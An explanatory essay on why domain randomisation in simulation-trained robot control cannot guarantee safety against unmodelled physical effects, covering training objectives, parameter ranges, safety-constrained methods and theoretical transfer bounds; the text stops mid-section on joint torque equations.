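# Why domain randomisation cannot cover the unknown failure modes of simulation-trained robot policies

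## What domain randomisation is

Domain randomisation trains a robot's controller in computer simulation so that it will also work on the real machine. Engineers build many simulated worlds, each with its own masses, friction, lighting or delays, and train a single controller in all of them. They hope the real world will then look like one more variation. Laboratories and companies use the method for walking humanoids, robot hands and household robots that fetch things.

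### Policies, simulators and rewards

A robot works in a loop. Sensors measure its body and surroundings, software chooses an action from the measurements, motors carry out the action, and the sensors measure the result. The policy is the part of the software that chooses the action. It is a function, usually a neural network, from sensor readings to commands. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trains a policy for an arm that pushes a puck to a marked spot on a table. About 25 times a second, the policy takes in 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck and outputs seven numbers, one change of angle for each joint.

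Reinforcement learning finds such a function by trial and error. An engineer defines a reward, a number that scores each moment of an attempt. The policy runs for a limited time, called an episode, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. In the puck task, the reward is zero while the puck is within seven centimetres of the target and minus one otherwise.

This takes many attempts. Peng and colleagues used about 100 million control steps. At 0.04 seconds a step, a real arm would have had to push pucks for about 46 days without a break, but a cluster of 100 processor cores simulated them in eight hours. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real attempts also use up equipment and the time of the people who supervise them and put things back. A failed attempt can also break something.

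A physics simulator is a program that stores the state of a modelled robot and its surroundings and computes what that state will be a few thousandths of a second later. In the lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Shi writes this as x′ = f(x, u, e). The next state x′ depends on the current state x, the command u, and a list e of settings such as masses and friction coefficients. The simulator's programmers fix f, the form of the equations, and the user chooses e.

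Every simulator has a reality gap, which is the difference between how a robot and its surroundings behave in simulation and how they behave in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the performance gap, the difference between a given policy's score in simulation and its score in reality. A policy can have a small performance gap despite a wide reality gap if it tolerates the differences. But a policy can also come to depend on the simulator's errors, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator. The robot maker Figure writes in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

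### The procedure and its objective

Domain randomisation changes the training loop in one place. In outline it goes as follows.

1. Choose which of the simulator's settings will vary. Call the list of them ξ.
2. Choose a probability distribution μ over ξ, in practice usually a range for each parameter and a rule for drawing values from it.
3. At the start of an episode, draw one ξ from μ and set up the simulated world with those values.
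4. Run the policy in that world and record the rewards.
5. Adjust the policy to raise its average score, then return to step 3.

Write π for the policy and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps. The policy's expected return in the world with parameters ξ is

J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises this for one fixed ξ. Domain randomisation looks for the policy that maximises

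E over ξ∼μ of J(π, ξ),

the average return over all the worlds, each weighted by how often μ produces it. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, identify that outer average as the key difference from the standard problem. The worlds that the chosen parameters can produce form the randomised family.

On a real robot, nobody can give the policy the true value of ξ, so it must either act in a way that suits many values or infer the value from what has just happened. For example, if a puck slides further than expected, probably either the puck is light or the table is slippery. To make such inferences, the policy needs memory, so that it can use past observations as well as the current one.

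Step 3 draws the parameters once per episode, mostly by convention. Muratore and colleagues find no rigorous theoretical justification for this, but there are clear practical reasons. In their example, if the sizes of stacked cubes changed at every time step while their positions stayed fixed, the cubes would lose contact or sink into one another. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges*, a second 2026 survey with that main title, recommends redrawing each parameter on the timescale at which it varies in reality. Peng and colleagues did roughly this, keeping masses fixed for a whole episode but changing sensor noise and the delay between actions at every step.

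Their list came to 95 randomised parameters, partly because each link of the arm has its own mass and each joint its own damping. The table gives the ranges for these parameters and for a selection from *SSR* (2026), which trains a humanoid to cross varied terrain, and *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a mobile robot to work in kitchens using camera images.

| System | What varies | Range |
|---|---|---|
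| Peng and colleagues | Mass of each arm link | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| | Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| | Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| | Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
| | Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 Ns/m |
| | Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| | Controller gains | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| | Extra delay between actions | 1 to 8 ms on average |
| *SSR* | Mass added to the robot's base | −2 to 12.5 kg |
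| | Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default |
| | Ground friction | 0.2 to 1.25 |
| | Delay before an action takes effect | 0 to 2 control steps |
| | Camera orientation | up to 1° either way |
| *SimVLA* | Camera position | normal noise, standard deviation 3 cm |
| | Camera rotation | up to 5° either way |
| | Wall and floor materials | 33 and 18 kinds |
| | Static friction of handles | 0.3 to 0.8 |
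| | Object mass | 0.1 to 0.5 kg |

The distribution from which parameters are drawn matters as well as its range. Peng and colleagues drew masses, damping, friction and gains on a logarithmic scale, so that half of the simulated joints had more than twice the default damping. They had done little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved visibly differently when given the same commands, so the ranges had to be wide to compensate. Some later systems widen the ranges automatically as the policy improves.

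### From noisy sensors to humanoids

The idea is older than deep learning. According to Muratore and colleagues, Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that controllers would overfit to effects that exist only in simulation. In 1995 Nick Jakobi and colleagues, who used evolutionary algorithms to develop controllers, added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors during training. They achieved what Muratore and colleagues call arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Jakobi later set out conditions under which such transfer ought to work. These early methods mostly perturbed the controller's inputs and outputs, whereas recent ones change the simulator's parameters.

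Recent work on domain randomisation began with vision. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector on crude simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. On real camera images, it located objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. They suggested that with enough variety in the simulator, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

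Peng and colleagues extended the idea from appearance to dynamics in the same year. Their policy with memory moved the real puck to its target in 89% of 28 trials, against 91% in simulation. A memoryless policy trained with randomisation succeeded in 67% of 12 real trials, and a policy trained without randomisation failed in all ten. These are small samples from one easy task, but the difference between 0% and 89% is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, reported that randomising the dynamics made training about three times slower. It also said it increasingly believed that randomisation would matter more for general-purpose robots than better simulators or large fleets of real machines.

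Figure's walking controller is a commercial example of domain randomisation. The company simulated thousands of copies of its Figure 02 humanoid in parallel, each with its own physical parameters, and exposed them to different terrains, changes in the motors, trips, slips and shoves. A single network learned to control them all. Figure then ran that network on ten real robots without adjusting it between them. This is called zero-shot transfer because the policy runs on the real robot without further training there. The controller also relies on a separate feedback loop, which corrects the motor torques around a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the motor model. The announcement is evidence that the transfer works, but it included no count of falls or trials, so it gives little indication of how often the transfer fails.

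There are better numbers for FetchMan, a policy that has a Unitree G1 humanoid walk up to an object and pick it up. For *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 150,000 demonstrations in about as many simulated indoor scenes, roughly 650 hours of robot experience. They trained a network to imitate the demonstrations, then improved it with reinforcement learning in the simulator. The policy succeeded in 83% of 100 simulated tests and, with no real-world training data, in 73.3% of 30 real trials in new rooms. Thirty trials are too few to tell whether the real robot does worse than the simulated one. The target in these tests was always a bowl. A version trained on many kinds of object reached 62% in simulation, and on the real robot Rayyan and colleagues report only that it made some successful fetches and was noticeably less robust.

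Each episode varies the textures, lighting, camera optics and mounting, height of the supporting surface and position of the object, and adds small noise to the commands. The paper lists no variation in mass or friction coefficients. A separate, ready-made controller handles walking and balance, and the policy cannot recover from disturbances that this controller was not built to withstand. The 73.3% is therefore good evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar rooms, but very little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar physics.

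The randomisation does not explain the whole result either. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced the pretrained network that processes the camera images with another and changed nothing else, the imitation-trained policy's success rate fell from 67% to 42% in simulation. On the real robot, it fell from 56.7% to zero in ten trials. If the true success rate there had still been 42%, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been less than 1 in 200. Both versions had trained on the same randomised worlds, but that training had not prepared the second version for something in the real images.

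### What the variation leaves out

A parametric error in a simulator is one that the right setting can remove. If a simulated arm link weighs 2 kilograms and the real one weighs 2.3, correcting the mass removes the mismatch. A structural error remains at every setting because the simulator's equations leave out an effect. Most simulators, for example, treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, while real links bend and vibrate under load, and no value for mass or friction will make a rigid body bend. Shi draws the same line between parametric and non-parametric mismatches and puts complex aerodynamics, fluids and tyres among the latter. In the notation x′ = f(x, u, e), structural errors are in f and parametric errors are in e, which is the part that randomisation varies.

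The distinction is about physics, but what the engineers knew also matters for safety. Depending on what they knew, a randomised family can leave something out in three ways.

A simulator may include the right parameter but give it the wrong range. When Peng and colleagues fixed the puck's friction during training, success on the real robot dropped from 89% to 48%, and when they fixed the link masses, it dropped to 64%. A parameter can also be fixed by accident. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a robot hand that turns a cube. Its training software drew a random friction and mass for the cube but overwrote both before updating the model, so the policies trained throughout on a cube of 69.2 grams with a friction of 0.3. The paper reports this and does not claim robustness the policies were not trained for. Anyone who notices such a mistake can fix it by changing a few numbers.

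Engineers may also leave out an effect they know about. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of battery voltage, which sags under heavy load and reduces the available motor torque. Simulators rarely include this sag because it depends on temperature, age and recent use. Since the engineers know about the effect, they can add it to the model, test for it on the hardware, or restrict the robot to conditions where it hardly matters. A simpler substitute is random disturbance injection, which adds forces to the simulation without modelling their physical causes. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI's paper on a robot hand, acknowledges many effects that its simulator did not model and describes applying small random forces to the object during training.

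Another kind is the unconceived failure mode, a way of failing that nobody had thought of when the simulator and its tests were built. It has no parameter, no range and no entry on a list of known gaps. Nobody can give a current example, and past examples look foreseeable once someone has written them down. Some unconceived failures do turn up in simulation, when a random draw combines familiar conditions in a way no engineer had imagined, and finding them is one of the method's merits. The hard cases are those whose cause the simulator does not represent at all, because no number of draws from μ will produce them.

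Domain randomisation varies what the simulator represents and trains a policy to maximise its average performance across those variations. An effect absent from all of them doesn't contribute to that average, so training never directly rewards the policy for coping with it. The policy can cope with such an effect only if behaviour it learned for the simulated variations also happens to work there.

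Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the real puck, which made it slide more easily and changed its contact with the table. They had varied friction during training but had not simulated a bag of loose crisps. The arm still succeeded 91% of the time.

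## Averaging over simulated worlds, and what wider ranges cost

The arm handled the bag of crisps even though it was unlike anything in the training worlds. Conversely, a policy can fail in a world that its training distribution contains. Even if the simulator has the right equations and parameters, training can leave that failure in place because it rewards average performance across the simulated worlds.

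### Rare combinations

Suppose a robot hand drops an object only when the object is unusually heavy, its surface is unusually slippery and the motors respond unusually late, where "unusually" means in the worst 5% of each parameter's range. If the simulator draws the three values independently and uniformly, all three conditions occur together in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of episodes, or 1 in 8,000. If success scores 1 and failure 0, a policy that always drops the object in these episodes lowers its average score by only 0.000125. A change that raised the success rate by 0.1 percentage points in all other episodes would add about eight times as much, so it would raise the average even if it made the policy drop the object in every one of the rare episodes.

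The training signal is also irregular. About 60% of updates computed from 4,000 episodes will contain no example of the combination. A run of a million episodes would include about 125 examples, and the policy may not need even those if what it learned from heavy objects and from slippery ones carries over to objects that are both. Neural networks often interpolate this way, but the objective barely changes when they don't.

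Engineers can give a rare failure more weight by penalising it more heavily. If the penalty for a drop is 1,000 points instead of one, the same failure lowers the average by an eighth of a point, which is enough to influence training. But engineers have to know which failures to penalise this way, and a large penalty that appears once in thousands of episodes makes the training signal noisier.

If an engineer varies 20 independent parameters, and each range covers 90% of the values found on real robots and in real rooms, the chance that all 20 real values fall inside their ranges is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To cover 90% of the combinations, each range would have to cover about 99.5% of the real values. With the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues varied, ranges covering 90% each would include about 1 combination in 22,000.

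This calculation overstates the problem. Real parameters often vary together, many hardly affect the task, and a policy doesn't fail as soon as one value leaves its range. Still, an engineer who has checked every range separately has not checked the combinations, and when there are many parameters, most real robots will have at least one outside its training range.

A policy trained to do well on average can fail even under conditions that were common in training. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft, varying only the strength of its main engine. The default strength was 13, and training drew values uniformly from 8 to 20. The policies still failed with weak engines, although a quarter of the training episodes had used strengths between 8 and 11. Policies trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well across the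 whole range, so a single policy could land with both weak and strong engines.

Rarity cannot explain this result. Mehta and colleagues blame uniform sampling, which means that most of the training takes place in easy worlds. In another of their tasks, a policy lost good behaviour it had learned earlier. The evidence comes from a small simulated problem, one learning algorithm and a million training steps, so a larger network or a longer run might have closed the gap. Still, it shows that a policy may not be able to handle a value even when the training range includes it.

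### A safety limit met in simulation and broken on hardware

One response is to stop mixing safety with performance. The engineer gives each moment a cost c as well as a reward, for example 1 for every step in which the robot touches an obstacle. C(π, ξ) is then the expected total cost of policy π in the world with parameters ξ, discounted over time like the return J. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return among those that satisfy

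E over ξ∼μ of C(π, ξ) ≤ d,

where d is a budget for the total cost. A policy can no longer buy speed with collisions beyond the budget. But the limit applies to another average, and only to simulated worlds.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which this goes wrong. A robot chooses once between actions A and B. Either action leads at random to one of two places, where the robot then stays permanently. At every step, the reward and the cost are both 1 in the first place and both 0 in the second. In all the simulated worlds, A leads to the first place with probability ½ + ε and B with probability ½. In the real world, both probabilities are higher by ε.

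Take ε = 0.01 and set the budget to allow a 51% chance of ending up in the costly place. In simulation, A meets the budget with exactly a 51% chance and earns more reward than B, so training selects A. In reality, A has a 52% chance and exceeds the budget, while B, at 51%, would have met it. All the simulated worlds have the same bias, so no choice of the distribution μ helps. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, randomised training can be unsafe even when every simulated world is arbitrarily close to the real one.

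The overrun shrinks as ε does, and a robot that exceeds its budget only slightly is unlikely to worry anyone. The example refutes the claim that closeness guarantees compliance, but it doesn't show that small errors in a simulator lead to large accidents.

How large the overrun can get is the subject of a lemma in the same paper. In slightly simplified notation it reads

C_real(π) ≤ E over ξ∼μ of C(π, ξ) + (γL / (1 − γ)) · E over ξ∼μ of D(π, ξ).

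The first term on the right is the simulated cost that training controls. D(π, ξ) is the Wasserstein distance between the next state in the simulated world and the next state in reality, averaged over the situations the policy visits in simulation. The Wasserstein distance is the least average movement needed to turn one probability distribution into the other. L is an upper limit on how steeply the future cost can change between neighbouring states.

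The proof replaces real physics with simulated physics one step at a time. Each replacement moves the robot to a slightly different next state, which changes the future cost by at most L times the distance moved. Adding up these changes gives the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large total. The bound is also uninformative where L is very large, as it might be at the edge of a table, where a millimetre determines whether an object stays or falls.

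Nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot. As and colleagues replace it with something the simulator can supply. At each training step, they give the same state and command to several simulated worlds with different parameters and measure how much the predicted next states differ. They add up the variances of the state's components, call the sum v(s, a), and train with the cost

c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a),

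where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulated worlds disagree. For a pole balanced on a cart, these are strong pushes while the pole is near upright, which is also where a small modelling error would do the most damage. Eight worlds per step were enough to keep the costs within budget in three simulated tasks, and even 32 added little training time.

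They tried the method on two machines. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without leaving its arena or hitting any of three obstacles, with larger penalties for harder collisions. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It received a penalty whenever a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, because legs that swing too far can strike each other. They ran each policy five times on the real car and ten times on the real Go1.

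On both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware, while policies trained with the penalty stayed within it. The car also performed better with the penalty, because the ordinary policies drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods earned similar rewards, and the pattern was the same with a different learning algorithm. The trials are few, and the limit on the Go1 was a margin on joint angles, so the results don't show how often such robots would fall. But the ordinary policies clearly passed a safety test in simulation that they then failed on the real robot.

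The guarantee behind the penalty holds only if the weighted disagreement λv is at least as large as the mismatch it stands for. As and colleagues prove a relation between the two only for cases where the real physics is close to the mixture of simulated worlds and the predictions always have some minimum spread. Without that spread, simulated worlds that share an error can make the same wrong prediction, so the penalty is small where it should be large.

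Choosing λ also involved the real robots. The recommended procedure starts with a large value, tests the policy on the hardware, and lowers λ until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe if the starting value is large enough, which an engineer has to judge from knowledge of the simulator.

A simpler precaution did less well. When As and colleagues trained the car in simulation with stricter cost budgets, down to zero, the real cost fell, but not by enough. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation.

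### Harder worlds, wider ranges and the worst case

Defenders of domain randomisation can answer much of this criticism by changing how the simulator samples its worlds. Two different methods for doing so are both abbreviated ADR.

Mehta and colleagues' method, active domain randomization, keeps the ranges fixed but samples more often from the parts where the policy performs poorly. A set of small networks proposes parameter values. The policy runs once in the proposed world and once in a reference world with default values, and a discriminator network learns to identify which world the recorded motion came from. The proposing networks are rewarded when the discriminator identifies the world correctly, so they move towards worlds where the policy behaves differently from normal. The policy then trains on those worlds until the difference fades.

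In the spacecraft task, the proposals were spread almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps. They then concentrated on strong engines until the policy had mastered them, and moved to weak ones towards the end. The final policy performed almost as well as the one trained on the hand-picked difficult range. Mehta and colleagues also ran tests on a small real arm, varying its motor torque in one task and the friction of a puck in another, with 125 attempts per method in each setting. The policies trained with active randomisation did as well as or better than those trained with uniform sampling, and their results varied less.

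Automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI used for its Rubik's cube hand, samples simulation parameters from a distribution that changes during training (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*). The parameter ranges start narrow and widen as the policy succeeds near their edges. Engineers therefore have to guess much less about how wide each range should be, and an untrained policy doesn't face worlds it cannot yet handle. But the ranges widen according to the policy's ability, so they may not include the real robot's values. Neither method adds a parameter that is missing from the engineers' list.

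Worst-case training, also known as robust reinforcement learning, drops the average altogether. It looks for the policy that maximises

the minimum over ξ of J(π, ξ),

so the policy is only as good as its performance in the least favourable simulated world. The combination that occurs once in 8,000 episodes now matters as much as any other, provided the algorithm can find it. In one version, which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017, a second network learns to push the robot in whatever way most disrupts the task while the policy learns to resist.

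This is the natural objective for safety, but it is harder to train. Mehta and colleagues note that training two networks against each other tends to be unstable. According to As and colleagues, the world with the lowest reward need not be the one with the highest safety cost, which complicates the search when a policy has to satisfy both.

The worst case also depends heavily on where the range ends. If one world in the family is impossible, every policy fails there, and the minimum no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Active randomisation, which also favours difficult worlds, had a similar problem when Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength go as low as 6. At that strength the craft always hits the ground too fast, so the method concentrated on impossible landings and produced useless policies. Raising the lower limit to 8 fixed the problem.

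Even perfect worst-case training would choose the wrong action in the example of the two places. All the simulated worlds there have the same probabilities, so the worst of them is identical to the average.

### The price in caution

A policy without memory has to choose one action for all the simulated worlds that give it the same observation. Suppose the correct push for an object is between 1 and 3 newtons, depending on a friction coefficient the robot cannot observe. If all values in that range are equally likely, the push that minimises the average squared error is 2 newtons, and that error is 0.33. If the engineer widens the range to between 1 and 9 newtons, the best push becomes 5 newtons and the average squared error rises to 5.33. The range is four times as wide, and the error is sixteen times as large. A robot that needs a push of 2 newtons got exactly that under the narrower range,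 but now gets a push 3 newtons too strong.

When a policy can correct a wrong push but a strong push may do damage, the best compromise is often to move gently. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) expected memoryless policies to behave this way, and one of their experiments shows an extreme case. A robot arm had to tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target without falling off. A memoryless policy trained without randomisation succeeded every time in simulation but dropped the object in all seven real trials. One trained with randomised parameters never dropped the object on the real robot, but it never got the object to the target either.

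Whether that is an improvement depends on what the robot is for. The second policy would get a perfect score on a test that counted only falls, but in simulation it reached the target in 40% of trials. The first policy reached it in 100%, though the comparison is not quite fair because Valassakis and colleagues tested each policy in worlds drawn the same way as its training worlds.

Besides making the policies cautious, randomisation took several days of trial and error to set up. The three tasks had between 31 and 67 parameters to randomise, and the effect of changing one range depended on all the others. Some combinations made the simulator behave so badly that they harmed training. But on the simplest task, moving the arm to a point above the table, randomisation did raise the memoryless policy's real-world success rate from 19% to 62%.

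A policy with memory should lose less performance when the ranges widen, because it can infer the friction instead of using one compromise behaviour for every value. Iannotta and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm that pushed a box to within three centimetres of a target. They trained a separate network to summarise recent movements in a few numbers, which they call the context, and gave the policy both the context and the current observation. They compared several ways of training the summary and, in simulation only, a policy that received the true parameter values.

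Comparing that last policy with the one given no information about the parameters shows how much not knowing them lowers the success rate. When the box's mass, friction and centre of mass all varied, the informed policy succeeded in 95% of simulated trials and the uninformed one in 68%, in the same kinds of world. When the centre of mass did not vary, the figures were 97% and 93%, so varying it accounted for most of the difference.

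The real-robot tests used three training runs per method and 60 attempts per policy. The best-scoring context method, which learned its summary by predicting the next state, raised success from 69% to 78% with a fixed centre of mass and from 32% to 48% with a varying one. A second method, which learned to estimate the true parameters directly, gave no clear gain (71% and 33%). A third varied so much between training runs that one of its three policies failed even in simulation. Context helps but doesn't remove the reality gap. With a varying centre of mass, the best method still fell from 78% success in simulation to 48% on the robot.

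Valassakis and colleagues had found the opposite on some of their tasks, where policies with memory did worse on the real robot than those without. They suspected that their episodes of six to eight seconds were too short for a policy to learn much about its world, or that their memory policies needed more tuning. Peng and colleagues had found memory helpful. Memory seems able to recover some of the performance lost to wide ranges, but getting it to do so takes some work.

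### Where more variation helps

The evidence favours wide randomisation more when it varies what a robot can see. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained one on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five two-armed tasks, varied one factor or several, and ran more than 10,000 real trials. The table gives real success rates for two of the tasks and the plain average over all five.

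| What varied in training | Stacking two bowls | Hitting a block with a hammer | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.2% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 27.3% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 31.5% | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 40.4% | 2.7% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 42.3% | 4.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 49.6% | 6.5% | 26.6% |
| All five | 63.1% | 11.5% | 37.8% |

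Changes in geometry helped more than changes in appearance, and varying everything helped most. Jin and colleagues also redrew some settings at every simulation step instead of once per episode. For background textures, this raised real-world success by 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the task. They kept table height and distracting objects fixed within an episode.

These results show no sign of the caution that hidden parameters produce, probably because a different table height or camera position is visible in the image and the policy can adjust to it at once. Mass and friction are much harder to infer from a single image. None of the five factors was a hidden physical property, so the study doesn't show that ranges for such properties can be widened without hurting performance.

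Randomisation was also only part of what improved transfer. Jin and colleagues started with a slightly different version of the model, which succeeded in 5.6% of real trials after imitation alone. Further training by reinforcement learning in a simulator without variation raised the average success rate to 33.4%, and including variation in that stage raised it to 42.8%.

Another approach keeps the ranges modest and corrects errors while the robot is operating. Jia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning*, trained a four-legged robot on flat simulated ground with standard ranges for speed and load. The ordinary policy collapsed immediately on real sand and gravel. They then added a correction that uses measured motion and simple equations of motion to estimate the slowly changing part of the model's error. With this correction, the robot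 crossed sand, gravel, lawn and flagstones. The experiment shows that a robot can cope with unfamiliar ground without wider ranges, but it does not show how well broader terrain training would have worked, because the ordinary policy had never trained on uneven ground.

To test the advice to randomise more widely, As and colleagues trained policies on a simulated version of their car. They varied the throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can go, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9. At every width, the policies remained unsafe in the test simulator, which included forces between the tyres and the ground that the training simulator lacked at every throttle setting.

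## Physical effects that no parameter setting reproduces

The tyre forces missing from that training simulator are a structural error. Several groups have proved that domain randomisation works under stated conditions. Their proofs help explain the method's successes but assume that the simulator has no structural errors.

### A guarantee inside the family

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) treat the simulator as a set of M worlds that share the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Each episode lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They assume that randomised training finds the policy, with or without memory, that has the highest average return over the M worlds. They also assume that the real world is one of the M worlds, though nobody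 knows which.

They measure the outcome by what might be called the policy's shortfall,

shortfall(π) = V*_real − V_real(π),

where V_real(π) is the return of policy π in the real world and V*_real is the highest return any policy could achieve there. Their own name for it is the sim-to-real gap, but it compares two policies in reality and involves no simulated score. The worst possible shortfall is H, so a bound is informative only if it grows more slowly than H.

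How fast the bound grows depends on how easily a policy can tell the worlds apart. The set is δ-separated if, for every pair of worlds, there is some state and action after which the probabilities of the next states differ by at least δ in total. For two worlds with different friction, that action might be a short push. With separation, the shortfall is at most of the order of

D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴,

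where S is the number of states and D measures how long the robot may need to get from one state to another. Because H appears only inside logarithms, a long episode costs little more than a short one. Without separation, the bound is of the order of

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)).

This also grows more slowly than H, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues prove that for some sets of worlds every policy has a shortfall of order √(DMH), so the dependence on H cannot be improved much.

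The proof for separated worlds constructs a policy that uses memory to identify which world it is in. The policy takes two candidate worlds, goes to the state where they differ most, tries the action that distinguishes them many times and discards the candidate that fits the outcomes less well. It repeats this until one candidate remains, then acts optimally for that world until the episode ends. A policy without memory cannot compare outcomes like this, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to H. When the worlds are too similar to separate, the constructed policy acts on the most promising candidate until the observations contradict it.

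The bounds describe a trend but don't supply a usable number for an actual robot. With 100 worlds, and with D and the unstated constant factor set to 1, the bound without separation falls below H only for episodes of more than about 21 million steps, or ten days at 25 decisions a second. The true shortfall may be far smaller, because the bound has to hold for the least favourable set of worlds.

D is an upper limit on the expected time a robot needs to get from any state to any other by the quickest route, so assuming a finite D means assuming that the robot can always recover from its mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H.

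A robot that identifies its environment by trial and error can't continue if an early trial breaks it. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller, at first without randomisation, to swing a pendulum upright by driving a cart. It worked in simulation. On the real cart, it swung the motor voltage almost from one 10-volt limit to the other in under 0.05 seconds. The wheels slipped, the plastic broke, and the experiment ended after about two seconds. Xu and Tran suspect that sensor noise and errors in the model caused the failure. They then smoothed the voltage, randomised the parameters and widened the ranges gradually, and the pendulum swung up in all their experiments.

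### Where the proof uses the real world

A short lemma connects the constructed policy to the one that randomised training finds. It has four steps.

1. Suppose the constructed policy falls short by at most C in each of the M worlds.
2. Randomised training finds the policy with the best average return, so the average shortfall of that policy is also at most C.
3. A shortfall cannot be negative. The shortfalls in all M worlds therefore add up to at most MC, and none of them exceeds MC.
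4. The real world is one of the M worlds, so the shortfall there is at most MC.

Steps 1 to 3 concern only the simulator. Only step 4 connects the simulator to the robot, and it assumes that the real world is in the set. If that assumption is false, the first three steps are still true but imply nothing about the robot.

The constructed policy depends on the true world being one of its candidates. It eliminates candidates until one remains, even if the true world was never among them. In that case, it acts optimally for the wrong world for the rest of the episode.

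Real simulators have continuous parameters and therefore infinitely many worlds. For these, Chen and colleagues replace MC with

C/ν + Lε,

where ν is the probability that training draws a world within distance ε of the real one, and L limits how much the policy's return can change over that distance. This version tolerates real values that training never hits exactly, but it needs the draws to come close often enough. If each of 20 independent parameters has to land in one particular tenth of its range, ν is 10⁻²⁰ and the bound is useless. If the equations lack an effect that matters, there may be no world nearby at all. Then ν is zero and there is no bound.

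Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, obtained a sharper result for a simpler kind of system, in which the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + w.

Here x is the state, u the command and w random noise, and the matrices A and B are unknown. An engineer runs N experiments on the real system with random commands, estimates A and B by least squares, and calculates a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true values. Domain randomisation then draws systems uniformly from that region and selects the linear controller with the lowest average cost. Once N is large enough, the excess cost over the best possible controller falls in proportion to 1/N, which is the fastest rate any method can achieve.

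Worst-case design over the same region has a larger bound on its excess cost when data are plentiful. But it may need fewer experiments before its guarantee applies, since it can keep a system stable even with a rough estimate.

The theorem covers much narrower ranges than roboticists usually choose. The sampled region must have a diameter of at most 1/256, in the units of the matrix entries, and far less for systems that are hard to control. The bound also contains a term proportional to the variance of the sampled parameters, so widening the range weakens the guarantee. The theorem therefore applies to small variations around a system that someone has already measured.

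The family includes every linear system of the right size, but it still assumes that the real system is linear. If it isn't, more experiments shrink the region around the best linear approximation, and the engineer grows more certain of a wrong model. Matni, Pappas and Recht, two of whom co-wrote the paper, seem to accept this limit. In the slides *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, they assign "known unknowns" to design before deployment and "unknown unknowns" to monitoring during operation.

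*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) allows the simulator's parameters φ to be wrong, but still assumes that some setting φ_t describes the real system. It bounds the error in a policy's predicted return by a multiple of ‖φ − φ_t‖, the distance between the two settings. As and colleagues don't need this assumption for their bound, but they need real data to calculate it. They attribute the failure in their example of the two places partly to the lack of a simulated world that matches the real one.

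### Parameter changes as added torques

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, describe exactly what a set of equations can cover. A simulator of a jointed robot solves

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact = τ_output.

The joint angles are q, their speeds q̇ and their accelerations q̈. M(q)q̈ is the torque needed to accelerate the links, C covers forces that arise from motion, such as centrifugal force, and G is gravity. τ_contact is the torque from the robot's contact with the ground or other objects, and τ_output is the torque the motors deliver.

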